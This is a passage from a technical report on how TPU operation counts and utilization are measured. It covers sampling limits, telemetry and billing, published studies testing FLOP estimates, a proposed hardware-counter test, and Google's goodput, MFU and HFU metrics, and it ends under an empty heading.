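The independence assumption is doubtful for training, because a training run repeats nearly the same step thousands of times. If each step takes exactly 250 milliseconds, with 125 milliseconds of multiplication followed by 125 of waiting for other chips, then four steps take exactly one second and every sample falls at the same point in the step. The reported utilization would be 100% or 0% for the entire run, and collecting more samples wouldn't help.

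Real step times are less exact, but a small difference may not be enough to make the hourly average accurate. If each step takes 250.01 milliseconds, every sample falls 0.04 milliseconds earlier in the step than the one before. The samples take about 1.7 hours to cover the whole step. In one hour they cover only 144 milliseconds of it, so the hourly average could be anywhere from 13% to 87%, depending on where they start.

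Regular steps can also improve the estimate. If a step takes 251 milliseconds, each sample falls four milliseconds earlier in the step than the one before, so the samples cover the whole step about once a minute. Because they are evenly spread, their hourly average would usually be closer to 50% than that of independent samples.

Random variation in step length also helps, but slowly. If step times vary independently with a standard deviation of one millisecond, the total variation after a minute is only about 15 milliseconds. Samples taken a few seconds apart would still fall at nearly the same point in the step. Google could avoid the problem by adding a random delay before each sample, but it doesn't document whether it does.

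Averaging over many chips may not help much either. Chips that train one model together usually perform the same part of a step at the same time. If Google also samples them at the same time, 1,000 readings from these chips contain far less independent information than 1,000 readings from chips running unrelated programs.

A 10-microsecond sample is shorter than many single operations. The matrix multiplication in the example layer takes at least 174 microseconds on a v5e. The eight readings in the two sample outputs from `tpu-info` are all between 13.6% and 15.2%, whereas a program that alternates between large multiplications and waiting should produce some readings near its peak and others near zero. The program may have used the core at a steady low rate, or the command may display an average of many samples.

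Google Cloud says the underlying metrics refresh at most once a second, so displaying them more often doesn't provide more information. One of the sample outputs refreshes every 0.1 seconds, which would show the user each value about ten times.

GKE records TensorCore utilization every 60 seconds, so the stored record could contain even fewer samples. Under the assumptions above, the standard error for an hour is still 0.83 points if each stored value is an average of the previous 60 samples, but it rises to 6.5 points if GKE keeps only the latest sample.

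### No running total of operations

Google Cloud labels most of its metrics as gauges, which give the value at one moment or over a short period, or cumulative metrics, which are running totals. Duty cycle, TensorCore utilization, memory bandwidth utilization and all the chip counts are gauges.

None of the TPU metrics in Google Cloud's list is a running total of operations. The cumulative ones count network packets, memory errors and PCIe bus errors, or record data transfer delays. GKE reports the cumulative CPU time each container has used, but its TensorCore metric is a percentage.

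The difference matters when readings are missing. Suppose a chip's metrics are read only at noon and one o'clock. If its packet counter rises from 5 billion to 8 billion, the chip sent 3 billion packets in that hour, provided that the counter didn't restart. If its TensorCore utilization is 50% at both times, the chip could still have been idle for almost the whole hour.

Calculating TensorCore utilization requires a number of operations, but Cloud Monitoring publishes only the percentage. A user who wants FLOPs has to reverse the calculation. For a v6e that averages 50% for an hour, this gives

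0.5 · 918 trillion · 3,600 = 1.65 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs.

This assumes that the metric measures matrix arithmetic, all of it in bf16. If the program used 8-bit inputs throughout, the total would be twice as high. A standard error of 0.83 percentage points changes the result by less than 2%, so if the samples are close to independent, the metric's unclear definition adds much more uncertainty than sampling does.

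Other metrics could help check such a total. Google reports each chip's power draw in watts and the temperature of its matrix unit. A throttling indicator gives the share of clock cycles that a core skipped, which can show whether a slower clock lowered XProf's utilization figures during a profile.

The TPU Monitoring Library also reports how long compiled programs take to run, as a mean and four percentiles. It doesn't report the number of runs, but a user can sometimes work it out. If a chip has a duty cycle of 100% for an hour and its only program takes 250 milliseconds on average, the program ran about 14,400 times. Multiplying that count by XLA's FLOP estimate for one run would give a total for the hour, which would have the same weaknesses as the estimate. The calculation fails if the chip ran a mixture of programs, because the library doesn't report how many runs of each program its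 figures include.

### Identifying the program with TPU-Z

TPU-Z, a debugging tool in libtpu, shows which program each core is running. It takes a snapshot of every core attached to a host, including SparseCores. The most useful fields for identifying work are these:

| Field | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| Program fingerprint | The program on the core |
| Program ID | One launch of a program on a core |
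| Run ID | One execution of a program |
| Launch ID | The current or most recent launch |
| Program counter | The instruction the core has reached |
| HLO location | The XLA operation that contains the instruction |

Google built TPU-Z to find out why a job has stalled. When many chips train a model together, one stuck chip can leave the rest waiting. An engineer can compare the program counters and run IDs of all the cores to find the one that has fallen behind. In Google Cloud's example, a TensorCore on run 81 has reached instruction 17,776, part of an operation called `fusion.11`.

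TPU-Z reports a fingerprint of the program on the core, which the other monitoring metrics lack; the duty cycle, for example, can't distinguish one program from another. Someone with the compiled program could match its fingerprint to the reported one and then calculate the FLOPs in each run from the HLO graph. Google doesn't say how it computes the fingerprint, so it isn't clear which changes to a program would alter it.

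The run ID might also give the number of runs. If it increases by one with each run, a core whose run ID goes from 81 to 1,150 has completed 1,069 runs. For the 32-layer model, which needs 1.10 TFLOP per run, that would be about 1,180 TFLOP. However, Google defines the run ID only as an identifier. The small numbers in its examples look sequential, but users would need to check whether the number ever skips or restarts, and whether different programs share the same sequence.

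Snapshots can miss a program that starts and finishes between them. They can also be incomplete. One sample output in the `tpu-info` guide contains a launch ID that the tool couldn't parse and instructions that it couldn't match to any HLO operation.

To build a history, users must take snapshots repeatedly and save them. Google's example script takes snapshots from a background thread in the same program that runs the model, and prints them without saving them. Cloud Monitoring's list of TPU metrics doesn't include the fingerprints or run IDs.

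### Who controls the readings

The AI Telemetry Collector runs on a machine where the customer has root access. Google's Ubuntu images for TPUs include it and start it at boot, but Chatterjee and Nasiri give a one-line command for stopping it. Customers who use another operating system have to start the collector themselves and give it the special privileges it needs to read directly from the hardware.

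Customers can also change how often the collector takes readings, or have it send them to their own monitoring system. Google Cloud's *Monitor TPUs* gives commands for replacing the entire default configuration. If a customer supplies a new list of destinations that leaves out Google Cloud, the collector stops sending readings to Cloud Monitoring, even though the TPU is still running.

These options help companies that already have their own dashboards, but they also mean that Google has a complete record of a chip's utilization only if the customer keeps the collector running. TensorCore utilization comes from the device, so a missing or outdated copy of libtpu doesn't affect it, but the reading still passes through software that the customer controls.

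For graphics chips, Google also collects "out-of-band" metrics at the infrastructure layer, according to the *GCE GPU monitoring guide*. Google's TPU guides don't specify which TPU metrics, if any, it collects this way. The number of available chips in a reservation probably comes from Google's own systems, since it has to include chips that aren't attached to any virtual machine. Customers could learn more by stopping the collector and checking which metrics continue to update.

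Google assigns chips to virtual machines, and its audit logs record who made each call to create, update or delete a TPU. From these records, Google can determine how long a customer had access to a chip, even if the customer turned off all the monitoring software.

Google bills for that time, not for operations. Google Cloud's *Cloud Tensor Processing Units (TPUs)* states that all Cloud TPU pricing is per chip-hour. Before Ironwood became generally available, the listed prices started at $2.70 for a v6e, $4.20 for a v5p and $1.20 for a v5e, with discounts for one- or three-year commitments. A separate Google Cloud price list for flex-start, a cheaper way to rent TPUs, gives an hourly rate of $1.35 per v6e chip.

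According to an older version of Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU pricing*, charges accrued while a TPU was in the "READY" state, and Google billed for single devices by the second. A TPU in this state was available to the customer but not necessarily running a program. For Ironwood, Google Cloud's *SKU Groups* lists billing items such as "TPU7x running in London", which identify the type of chip and the location but not the amount of arithmetic.

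At these prices, running four v6e chips for a day (96 chip-hours) costs $259.20. The bill is the same whether each chip performs no bf16 FLOPs per hour or its maximum of 3.3 × 10¹⁸.

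## Tests that compare estimates with measured behavior

Testing a FLOP estimate requires an independent count from the same run. Most published TPU studies instead compare predicted running times with measured ones, because anyone with access to a chip can time a program. An accurate time prediction is weak evidence that the underlying operation count is correct. Suppose a multiplication requires 100 TFLOP and the chip runs it at 80% of its peak rate. Dividing the correct count by the peak rate gives a time that is 20% too short, while dividing an incorrect count of 125 TFLOP by the same rate gives exactly the right time.

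### Predicted running times

Dang, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *SCALE-Sim TPU*, tested a simulator that calculates how many clock cycles a systolic array needs to multiply two matrices. They gave the simulated machine one 128 × 128 array and tried matrices with dimensions from 32 to 4,096. They then ran the same multiplications on a TPU v4 and recorded the running times, leaving out transfers from HBM. For each of three size ranges, they fitted a straight line:

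time = α × simulated cycles + β.

Here α is the time per simulated cycle and β is a fixed overhead. The line explained about 79% of the variation in running time for the smallest matrices and over 97% for the medium and large ones. These percentages partly reflect the range of sizes. In the large group, the biggest multiplication needs 64 times as much arithmetic as the smallest, so even a crude simulator would predict that it takes much longer.

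Predictions for individual multiplications were less accurate, with an average error of 32.2%. The paper says the fit is best for medium sizes in one section and worst for them in another, possibly because it also switches between describing one line for each size range and a single line for all sizes.

This study tests only running time, and its method would hide any constant error in the simulated cycles. If the simulator counted twice as many cycles as it should, the fitted α would be half as large and the predictions would stay the same. The line fits well even though the simulated machine has one array and a v4 chip has eight.

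For elementwise operations, Dang and colleagues trained a statistical model on measured running times instead of simulating the hardware. The model's only inputs were the size and shape of the arrays, so it used no operation count. Its median error was 1.78% for addition and 2.55% for ReLU, a common activation function, and these were their most accurate predictions.

*Evaluating Cross-Architecture Performance Modeling of Distributed ML Workloads Using StableHLO* (Svedas, Laubeuf and colleagues, 2026) predicted the time of whole training steps for versions of the Llama 3 language model with 0.1 to 3 billion parameters, running on eight TPU v3 cores. An analytical estimator calculated the FLOPs and bytes of each operation, divided them by the chip's peak rates and took the longer of the two times. A separate simulator added the communication between cores. XProf supplied both the peak rates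 and the measured times used for comparison.

The analytical estimates were off by 19–24%. Because Google's TPU compiler is closed source, Svedas and colleagues had to optimize the program with XLA's GPU settings and assume that the TPU compiler would make similar changes. The error therefore combines differences between the two compiled programs, the gap between peak and actual speed, and mistakes in the communication model. Any error in the FLOP count would be mixed in with these and could partly cancel them.

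A more detailed hardware model didn't improve the estimates. COCOSSim, a cycle-by-cycle simulator, was off by about 18% on large matrix products and by 27–38% on full training steps. It took almost 14 minutes on average to produce an estimate, compared with about six seconds for the analytical method. Svedas and colleagues mainly attribute the errors to a lack of information about the TPU compiler's decisions, such as where it places data in on-chip memory.

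They also tried SCALE-Sim on single matrix products and found large errors. Dang and colleagues reported a good fit after using measured times to set α and β, so the two results are compatible.

### Similar arithmetic, very different running times

Google's demonstration of counter sampling shows that a FLOP count leaves out the time a program spends waiting for data. A matrix multiplication written in Pallas took 125.5 microseconds. A counter called `sync_wait` can show when such a kernel is waiting for data from HBM. Google then used triple buffering, which reserves space for three blocks of data so that the chip can load the next blocks while it multiplies the current one. The running time fell to 88 microseconds, and the waits fell sharply.

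Buffering affects when data arrive, so the kernel presumably did the same arithmetic both times. In that case, the improvement would appear in the FLOP rate, which depends on running time, but not in a static FLOP count. If the kernel were computing the 0.0344 TFLOP layer from earlier sections, its rate would have risen from 274 to 390 TFLOP/s.

The demonstration tests running time and waiting, but it could easily have tested an operation count as well. A counter of matrix instructions should give the same reading for both versions of the kernel. A lower reading for the faster version would mean the counter was measuring something other than completed work.

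Operations outside the matrix unit can make running time an even poorer guide to the amount of matrix arithmetic. Samaga, Yerram and colleagues (2025), in *A Faster Generalized Two-Stage Approximate Top-K*, studied how to find the largest values in an array, which some language models do to skip unimportant calculations. On a v5e, they selected the top 2% of the values produced by a matrix multiplication in one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B model. JAX's exact function took 27 times as long as the multiplication, which therefore accounted for less than 4% of the combined time.

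JAX's approximate selection function took nine times as long as the multiplication. Samaga and colleagues wrote a version that was 24 times faster, which made the multiplication and selection together 6.7 times faster. The multiplication needs the same number of FLOPs in every version, so a count of matrix FLOPs would leave out nearly all of the difference. This study also measures only running time, and it estimates the v5e's peak vector rate, about 6.14 TFLOP/s, by timing programs that keep the vector unit busy.

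Some studies report a FLOP rate without using any tool to count FLOPs. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SystolicAttention*, designed a new systolic array for attention and compared it with a v5e and with NeuronCore-v2, an Amazon chip. On the v5e, they ran JAX's FlashAttention kernel for one attention head, with 2,048 to 16,384 tokens and 128 numbers per token. They calculated the operations as

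FLOPs = 4 × (number of tokens)² × (numbers per token),

and divided by the measured time. With 16,384 tokens, the formula gives 0.137 TFLOP, which would take a v5e 0.70 milliseconds at its peak rate.

The formula counts the kernel's two matrix products and leaves out the exponentials and other steps between them. Using a formula is sensible for a Pallas kernel, which XLA can't analyze. However, the experiment tests only the running time, since it has no second operation count to compare with the formula's.

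The paper also says that the new design had 1.77 times the utilization of one commercial chip and 4.83 times that of the other, but it is inconsistent about which ratio applies to the v5e. The abstract gives 4.83 and the results section gives 1.77. Based on the paper's cycle counts, the new design should reach about 39% of its peak, so the v5e's utilization was probably either 8%, if the abstract is right, or 22%, if the results section is.

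Lin and colleagues also found that the systolic array on Amazon's chip was active about 45% of the time, but the chip achieved less than 25% of its peak FLOP rate. Multiplying the active time by the peak rate would have overestimated the FLOPs by 80% or more. Anyone converting a TPU's busy time into FLOPs would have to rule out a similar error.

### A benchmark based on profiler FLOPs

Hauck, Kabel and Gauger (2025) used the JAX profiler for the TPU performance figures in *Performance Benchmarking of Tensor Trains for Quantum-Inspired Homogenization*. A tensor train compresses a very large array into a chain of small ones. The researchers ran the basic tensor-train operations on a TPU v4, an Nvidia A100 and CPUs, using complex numbers with 32 bits each for the real and imaginary parts.

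The researchers timed each operation separately, averaging over 100 runs, and took the TPU's GFLOP/s from the profiler. For the A100, they used Nvidia's own tools instead, because the profiler missed work inside Nvidia's precompiled libraries and gave rates that were far too low. The profiler's TPU rates depend on XLA's estimate of the number of operations, but the paper describes no similar check of that estimate.

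In one set of TPU results, the reported rate for a compression step fluctuated once the problem had more than 2⁷ points, and sometimes exceeded the chip's theoretical peak. Hauck and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracy in the profiler. The step uses singular value decomposition (SVD), which breaks a matrix into simpler parts by repeated refinement. At about the same problem size, the SVD stopped converging and ran until it reached its iteration limit.

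XLA's habit of counting a loop body only once can't explain these results, since it would make the reported rate too low. The profiler may have overcounted in another way, for example by including both a loop and the operations inside it. But the theoretical peak may also have been wrong. Google publishes no peak rate for complex numbers, so Hauck and colleagues made their own estimate:

(275 TFLOP/s ÷ 2) ÷ 8 = 17.2 TFLOP/s.

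They divided by two on the assumption that 32-bit arithmetic runs at half the bf16 rate, and by eight because one complex multiply-add requires eight real FLOPs. The result is the number of complex multiply-adds the chip could perform per second. If the profiler counts real FLOPs, the comparable peak under the same half-rate assumption is 137.5 TFLOP/s, and a reading of 30 TFLOP/s would be possible.

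The authors could have checked this by profiling one complex matrix product of known size. For two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the profiler would report 0.550 TFLOP if it counts every real operation, or 0.137 TFLOP if it applies XLA's usual rule of two FLOPs per multiply-add without adjusting for complex numbers. Either result would have shown which peak to use.

For the SVD itself, they could have recorded the number of iterations, worked out the FLOPs in each one, and divided the total by the running time from their separate timer. This would have given a rate that didn't depend on the profiler. If this rate was below the peak and the profiler's was above it, they would have known the profiler's operation count was wrong.

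These doubts affect the paper's conclusion that memory limits several of the operations on the TPU, but not its comparisons of speed, which come from the separate timings. Hauck and colleagues calculated operational intensity by dividing the FLOP rate by the memory bandwidth. If the bandwidth also came from XProf's operation tables, the measured time cancels out, and the intensity is one compiler estimate divided by another.

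### A FLOP count tested on Nvidia hardware

*Pagoda* (Prashanthi, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025) compares an estimated operation count with hardware counters on Nvidia chips. Its tool calculates a neural network's FLOPs and memory traffic from the shapes of the network's layers. For a convolution, it counts two FLOPs per multiply-add and one per bias addition, plus an allowance for the activation function.

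Prashanthi and colleagues then ran five networks on an RTX 3090 graphics card and used Nsight Compute, Nvidia's profiler, to count the additions, multiplications and combined multiply-adds. They had to convert matrix instructions to FLOPs, as they would on a TPU, and assumed 2,048 FLOPs per instruction based on the chip's design.

| Network | Hardware count (billion FLOPs) | Estimate (billion FLOPs) | Estimate relative to hardware |
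|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (images) | 579.89 | 526.63 | 9.2% lower |
| MobileNetV3 (images) | 46.44 | 29.31 | 36.9% lower |
| YOLOv8n (object detection) | 545.09 | 565.75 | 3.8% higher |
| LSTM (text) | 0.80 | 0.75 | 6.3% lower |
| BERT Large (text) | 5,835.23 | 5,064.72 | 13.2% lower |

Four of the five estimates were within 15% of the hardware count. This agreement also supports the conversion factor, because a factor double or half the correct value would have caused much larger errors in networks dominated by matrix instructions.

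The exception, MobileNet, has many layers with few channels. Nvidia's software divides the work into tiles 64 or 128 wide, so padding filled much of each tile. To test this explanation, Prashanthi and colleagues changed the number of channels in one such layer to a multiple of the tile size. The difference between the layer's estimate and its hardware count fell below 6%.

The paper states that a network's FLOPs don't depend on the hardware. That is true of useful operations, but the MobileNet result shows that the number of operations a chip executes can depend on its tile size. The estimate and the hardware count for MobileNet could therefore both be correct, even though the hardware count is 58% higher.

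In the YOLO result, the estimate is higher than the hardware count, which padding can't explain. The software may have used a method with fewer operations than the formula assumes, or the allowance for activation functions may have been too large. The hardware count can therefore be lower than an estimate based on layer shapes.

### The missing comparison for TPUs

No known public test compares XLA's FLOP count with a TPU's matrix instruction count for the same run, though Google's engineers may well have done one internally. The user who found that a PyTorch counter was off by a factor of two compared it with XLA's count, not with a hardware reading.

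There are no known public bug reports of a wrong TPU FLOP figure in JAX, XLA or XProf, apart from the limitations that OpenXLA documents. This is weak evidence that the figures are right, because a wrong figure can look plausible as long as it stays below the chip's peak. Hauck and colleagues noticed a problem on each of the two types of accelerator they used and described both problems in their paper.

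### A test that would settle it

Anyone with access to an Ironwood chip could run the missing comparison. Ironwood is the best choice because it is the first TPU generation on which XProf can read counters at the start and end of a custom call. The programs below use bf16 inputs and run on one TensorCore to avoid mixing number formats or counting the same work twice.

Before importing JAX, the tester sets the flag `--xla_xprof_register_llo_debug_info=true`. According to OpenXLA, this records the compiler's full map of low-level instructions without adding runtime tracing. The map shows which array each matrix instruction uses and how the compiler divides the matrices. The tester leaves runtime bundle tracing off because it can add instructions to the program.

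The main counter is `count_matmul`. The tester also records cycles, vector instructions and bytes moved from HBM, which help explain unexpected counts. To remove activity that isn't part of the program, the tester captures 10 runs and then 20 runs, and subtracts the first reading from the second. Dividing the difference by 10 gives the count for one run. All readings below are per run.

For each program, the tester compares this count with two software figures, the result of `cost_analysis()` on the compiled program and XProf's FLOP total, which is built from the operations in the trace. The results should include the versions of JAX and libtpu, because either can change the figures.

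The first program multiplies two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, which takes 2⁴⁰ FLOPs, or 1.10 TFLOP. The table shows all other readings as multiples of this program's `count_matmul` reading.

| Program | Likely `cost_analysis()` result (TFLOP) | Expected `count_matmul`, relative to the dense program |
|---|---|---|
| Dense multiplication | 1.10 | 1 |
| Padded: second matrix has only 300 columns | 0.040 | 0.0625 or 0.037 |
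| Loop: 32 dense multiplications in a `scan` | 1.10 | 32 |
| Pallas: dense multiplication, with a stated cost ten times too high | 11.0, or no figure | 1 |
| Routing: eight experts, all in use | 1.37 | 1.25 |
| Routing: eight experts, one in use | 1.37 | 0.156 |

For the dense program, the tester divides 2⁴⁰ FLOPs by the counter reading to get FLOPs per instruction. Doubling any dimension should double the reading. If each instruction carries eight rows through a 256 × 256 array and the counter covers every array, the reading should be 1,048,576. If it is half that, the instruction map can help show whether each instruction carries 16 rows or the counter covers only one of two arrays. The tester must use the same conversion for the other programs, because a conversion fitted separately to each program would fit any reading.

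In the padded test, if the compiler places the 300 columns across the array, it has to pad them to 512, so the chip does 71% more work than XLA counts. If it sends them through the array as rows instead, it may pad them only to 304. The tester should check the instruction map and write down the expected reading before looking at the counter.

In the loop test, XProf's total should be about 35.2 TFLOP even if `cost_analysis()` gives the cost of a single pass. A second version should loop until the data meet some condition and record the number of passes. The counter should rise in proportion to the number of passes.

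Testers can give a Pallas kernel a false cost estimate to see whether a programmer's figure affects XLA's result. The false estimate should not affect the hardware counter. They can also run the kernel with two buffers and then three, as in Google's demonstration. The running time may change, but the number of matrix instructions should stay the same if the block size does not change.

**Routing.** Some language models contain several smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only one or a few of them. In this test, each of eight experts multiplies a block of 1,280 rows by its own 8,192 × 8,192 matrix. A conditional skips the multiplication for any expert that has no tokens assigned to it. The tester supplies the assignments, so the program doesn't need an extra matrix product to choose them. XLA's estimate includes all eight multiplications, so it should be the same whether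 the tokens use eight experts or one.

The counter passes if every reading is within 1% of the instruction count expected from the matrix shapes, the padding and the number of multiplications that ran. This limit can be stricter than the agreement in the Pagoda study because these programs do almost nothing except multiply matrices, and the tester knows the padding in advance. An instruction count also shouldn't vary between runs the way execution time does.

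XLA's count passes if it matches the dense program without correction and the padded and looped programs after the tester corrects for padding and repetition. To match the other two programs, the tester would need information that XLA's estimate doesn't include, namely the kernel's true operation count for the Pallas program and the number of experts that ran for the routing program.

The pattern of any failures would help locate the cause. If the dense and looped programs agree but the Pallas kernel's reading is too low, the counter may miss some instructions in custom kernels, or the kernel may divide the matrices differently; the instruction map would show which. If the reading changes when only the buffering changes, the counter probably includes waiting or repeated instructions, and no fixed conversion to FLOPs would work.

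## How Google measures efficiency across its own TPU fleet

Google runs its internal AI workloads on thousands of TPUs and measures how well it uses them with a metric called ML Productivity Goodput (MPG), described in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025). MPG compares the chip time that Google had available with the least time the fleet would have needed for the useful work it completed. It does not count the operations that the chips perform.

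### Scheduling, runtime and program goodput

MPG is the product of three fractions, all of them ratios of chip-time (the number of chips multiplied by hours).

| Factor | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling goodput | Time when jobs have all the chips they need at once | The fleet's total capacity |
| Runtime goodput | Time spent on progress that jobs go on to save | Time when jobs have all the chips they need at once |
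| Program goodput | Ideal time for the saved work | Time the saved work actually took |

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 chips for 100 hours, and one training job needs all of them. For 4 hours, ten chips are unavailable and the job can't run, so scheduling goodput is 96%. In the other 96 hours, the job spends 3.6 hours starting up, compiling and loading data. It also loses 6 hours of training when a failure wipes out everything since the last checkpoint, the most recent saved copy of the model. That leaves 86.4 hours of saved progress, and runtime goodput is 90%. Each training step takes 2 seconds, but at the chips' peak rate its arithmetic would take 1 second, so program goodput is 50%. The result is

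MPG = 0.96 · 0.90 · 0.50 = 43.2%.

The intermediate times cancel, so MPG is also the ideal time for the saved work, 43.2 hours, divided by the 100 hours available.

The separate factors show where the time went, but an improvement in one can lower another. If a better compiler cuts each step to 1.5 seconds, program goodput rises to 67% and the same number of steps takes 64.8 hours. If the 9.6 hours of startup and lost work stay the same, runtime goodput falls to 87%, even though the job finishes sooner.

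### The ideal execution time

The ideal time comes from the HLO graph as it stands before XLA optimizes it. Wongpanich and colleagues estimate the FLOPs from the graph's mathematical operations and the shapes of their inputs, then work out how long those FLOPs would take at the chip's theoretical peak:

program goodput = (FLOPs in the unoptimized graph / peak FLOP/s) / actual time.

A v5e running at its peak rate would finish the example layer from earlier sections in 174 microseconds. If the layer actually takes 200 microseconds, its program goodput is 87%. XProf would report the same utilization, because XLA's optimizations don't change the number of operations in this layer. The two figures differ when XLA adds or removes arithmetic.

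In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Wongpanich and colleagues explain their choice of the unoptimized graph with the example of a matrix product followed by a bias addition and an activation function. Fusing the three into one kernel reduces memory traffic but doesn't change the arithmetic. The ideal time therefore stays the same, and program goodput rises only if the fused program runs faster.

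Other optimizations change the amount of arithmetic. If a program multiplies the same two arrays twice, XLA can remove the duplicate, but the unoptimized graph still contains both products. If the example layer did this, its ideal time would be 349 microseconds and its actual time 200, so its program goodput would be 174%. The paper describes 100% as a perfect score, so Google may remove such duplicates before counting.

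The paper also doesn't explain how Google handles loops or custom calls. Google presumably corrects for loops, because counting each loop body only once, as `HloCostAnalysis` does, would give a well-optimized 32-layer model a program goodput of about 3%. Hand-written kernels are harder to account for, because their arithmetic is missing from the unoptimized graph too, and Google advises caution with XProf's goodput figure for them.

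Some programs can't come close to 100% program goodput however well engineers write them, because the ideal time includes only arithmetic. When a v5e multiplies a single row of activations by a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, the arithmetic takes 0.17 microseconds at the peak rate. Reading the weights from HBM takes at least 42 microseconds, which limits program goodput to about 0.4%.

### Why Google rejected utilization and rooflines

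Before MPG, Google's measures included occupancy (the share of chips allocated to jobs) and duty cycle. In the example above, if the job holds on to the other 990 chips while it waits for the missing ten, occupancy over the 100 hours is 99.96%. The duty cycle stays high during the 6 hours of training that are later lost to the failure. Wongpanich and colleagues object that a chip can also have a high duty cycle while it performs unnecessary or redundant computations. They say all these measures rest on the misconception that busy chips are productive.

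They also rejected the traditional roofline, because a program can score well on it even if a different set of operations would finish sooner. The roofline calculates an ideal time for each operation in the compiled program, based on whichever takes longer, its arithmetic or its memory traffic, so it only measures how close those particular operations are to their own limits.

Wongpanich and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in their conference talk slides with a reshape that uses 80% of the memory bandwidth and a convolution that reaches 90% of peak FLOP/s. Suppose the reshape takes 100 microseconds and the convolution takes 200, and a compiler then fuses them into one kernel that takes 210 microseconds by overlapping the memory traffic with the arithmetic.

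| | Separate operations | Fused kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Actual time | 300 µs | 210 µs |
| Ideal time under the roofline | 80 + 180 = 260 µs | 180 µs |
| Roofline score | 87% | 86% |
| Ideal time for program goodput | 180 µs | 180 µs |
| Program goodput | 60% | 86% |

Fusion makes the program 30% faster but slightly lowers its roofline score, so a compiler team trying to maximize that score would reject the change.

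### Results from the fleet

Scheduling goodput exceeded 95% for jobs of every size and was highest for the largest and smallest. Restarting very large jobs has a high overhead, so the scheduler tends to evict medium-sized ones instead, and small jobs usually finish before their chips are needed for other jobs.

Runtime goodput was higher for training than for serving models to users, where demand fluctuates. Goodput for bulk inference dropped for several months, partly because larger models did not fit on one chip and their weights took longer to load.

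Google tracked program goodput for its 150 most costly workloads and found that it rose after engineers changed one of XLA's algebraic simplifications. Program goodput tended to start low on a newly introduced chip and improve as engineers adapted the compiler and models to the chip.

Google gives almost no absolute values. The paper reports runtime goodput for groups of workloads, labeled only A, B and C, as a speedup relative to the fleet's top workloads at the start of the quarter. According to the slides, Google obscured the axes of its graphs for confidentiality. In the 2025 version, Wongpanich and colleagues say they can't provide specific measurements "for proprietary reasons" and call two of the graphs "notional".

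The clearest absolute figure for program efficiency comes from an earlier Google study, in which a 500-billion-parameter language model reached 72% FLOP utilization on 1,024 chips. Outsiders can't calculate the fleet's MPG from the published results, let alone its total FLOPs.

Google Cloud customers can measure part of this for their own jobs. *ML Goodput measurement*, a guide for users of MaxText, Google's library for training language models, describes a tool that reports how much time a job lost to startup, data loading, checkpointing and disruptions. The tool also compares each step's duration with an ideal step time, which users can set themselves.

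### Required and executed operations

The operations a model requires can differ from those the hardware executes. In training, they differ mainly because of rematerialization, in which the chip recalculates results it discarded earlier and so does more arithmetic to produce the same trained model.

In 2022, Chowdhery and colleagues at Google introduced a metric that leaves out the repeated work, in their paper on the PaLM language model. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) divides the FLOPs that a model requires by what the hardware could have done at its peak rate in the same time. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) restates the PaLM formula as

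MFU = tokens per second × (6N + 12LHQT) / peak FLOP/s.

Here N is the number of parameters, L the number of layers, H the number of attention heads, Q the size of each head and T the sequence length. The first term covers the weight matrices, with two FLOPs per parameter in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. The second term covers attention. The program's speed is the only aspect of its execution that affects the formula.

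Hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU) counts all the operations that the hardware executes, including recomputation. In *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022) reported both metrics for training runs on Nvidia A100 chips. They compared full recomputation, which repeats the forward pass of every layer, with a selective method that repeats only a part of the attention calculation that takes up a lot of memory but needs little arithmetic. The selective method also divided some of the remaining work differently among the chips.

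The table shows one training iteration of the paper's trillion-parameter model on 512 chips. The times and the utilization figures for selective recomputation are from the paper, and the other values follow from its formulas.

| | Selective recomputation | Full recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 71.5 s | 94.4 s |
| FLOPs the model requires | 6.43 × 10¹⁸ | 6.43 × 10¹⁸ |
| FLOPs the hardware executes | 6.51 × 10¹⁸ | 8.57 × 10¹⁸ |
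| MFU | 56.3% | 42.6% |
| HFU | 57.0% | 56.8% |

With full recomputation, a single iteration has two correct operation counts, one that includes the recomputed operations and one that doesn't, and they differ by a third. HFU is almost the same for both methods even though one takes 32% longer to make the same progress, so an engineer who looked only at HFU would see little reason to switch to the faster one.

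Even HFU is usually calculated from a formula. Korthikanti and colleagues describe their formula as a tight lower bound, and it leaves out padding. A hardware counter would include the padding, giving a third total for the same iteration.

MaxText also uses MFU, which its *Performance metrics* guide defines as the theoretically optimal step time divided by the measured step time. Program goodput has the same form. The guide advises against using the FLOPs that XLA reports, because they include rematerialization and may be wrong for Pallas kernels.

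Program goodput isn't always equivalent to MFU, because it may count recomputation as useful work. If XLA decides to recompute something, the extra work isn't in the unoptimized graph and doesn't raise the score. But JAX programmers can also request recomputation in their own code, and then the unoptimized graph includes it. Unless Google removes that recomputation, the ideal time for a training step that repeats its whole forward pass would be about a third too long.

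Despite its name, XProf's "Model GFLOPS/s" can include recomputation, because it uses XLA's count for the compiled program. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, calculates MFU on TPUs from the `model_flops` values in XLA's traces, so the result is probably closer to HFU.

People also disagree about which operations a model requires. MaxText used to count attention between every pair of tokens, but each token attends only to earlier ones, so MaxText later halved that part of its formula. If attention made up 90% of the old total, the change would lower the reported MFU by 45% without affecting the run. *Innata-0* (2026) gives two MFU figures for one video-model training run, 25.3% for the main network alone and 31.0% including a fixed network that processes the videos first.

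Mistakes in such formulas can be large. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job on 288 Nvidia chips with a reported MFU of 54.3%, one of the best in the company's fleet. The software's formula assumed that parts of the model worked on lists of 2,048 numbers, but the model had first compressed those lists to 512 numbers. Correcting the formula reduced the reported MFU to 18.5%.

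Pedersen and colleagues found the error with a metric that takes the opposite approach to Google's. It multiplies the share of cycles in which a chip's matrix hardware is active by the ratio of its clock speed to the maximum. For example, if the hardware is active for 60% of cycles and the clock runs at five sixths of its maximum, the result is 50%. The job with the wrong formula scored 25.6% on this metric. The metric needs no information about the model, which matters in a fleet where only about 20% of workloads reported an MFU. But it counts recomputation and padding, so unnecessary arithmetic can raise a program's score.

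### Wasted work in an efficiency score and in a meter

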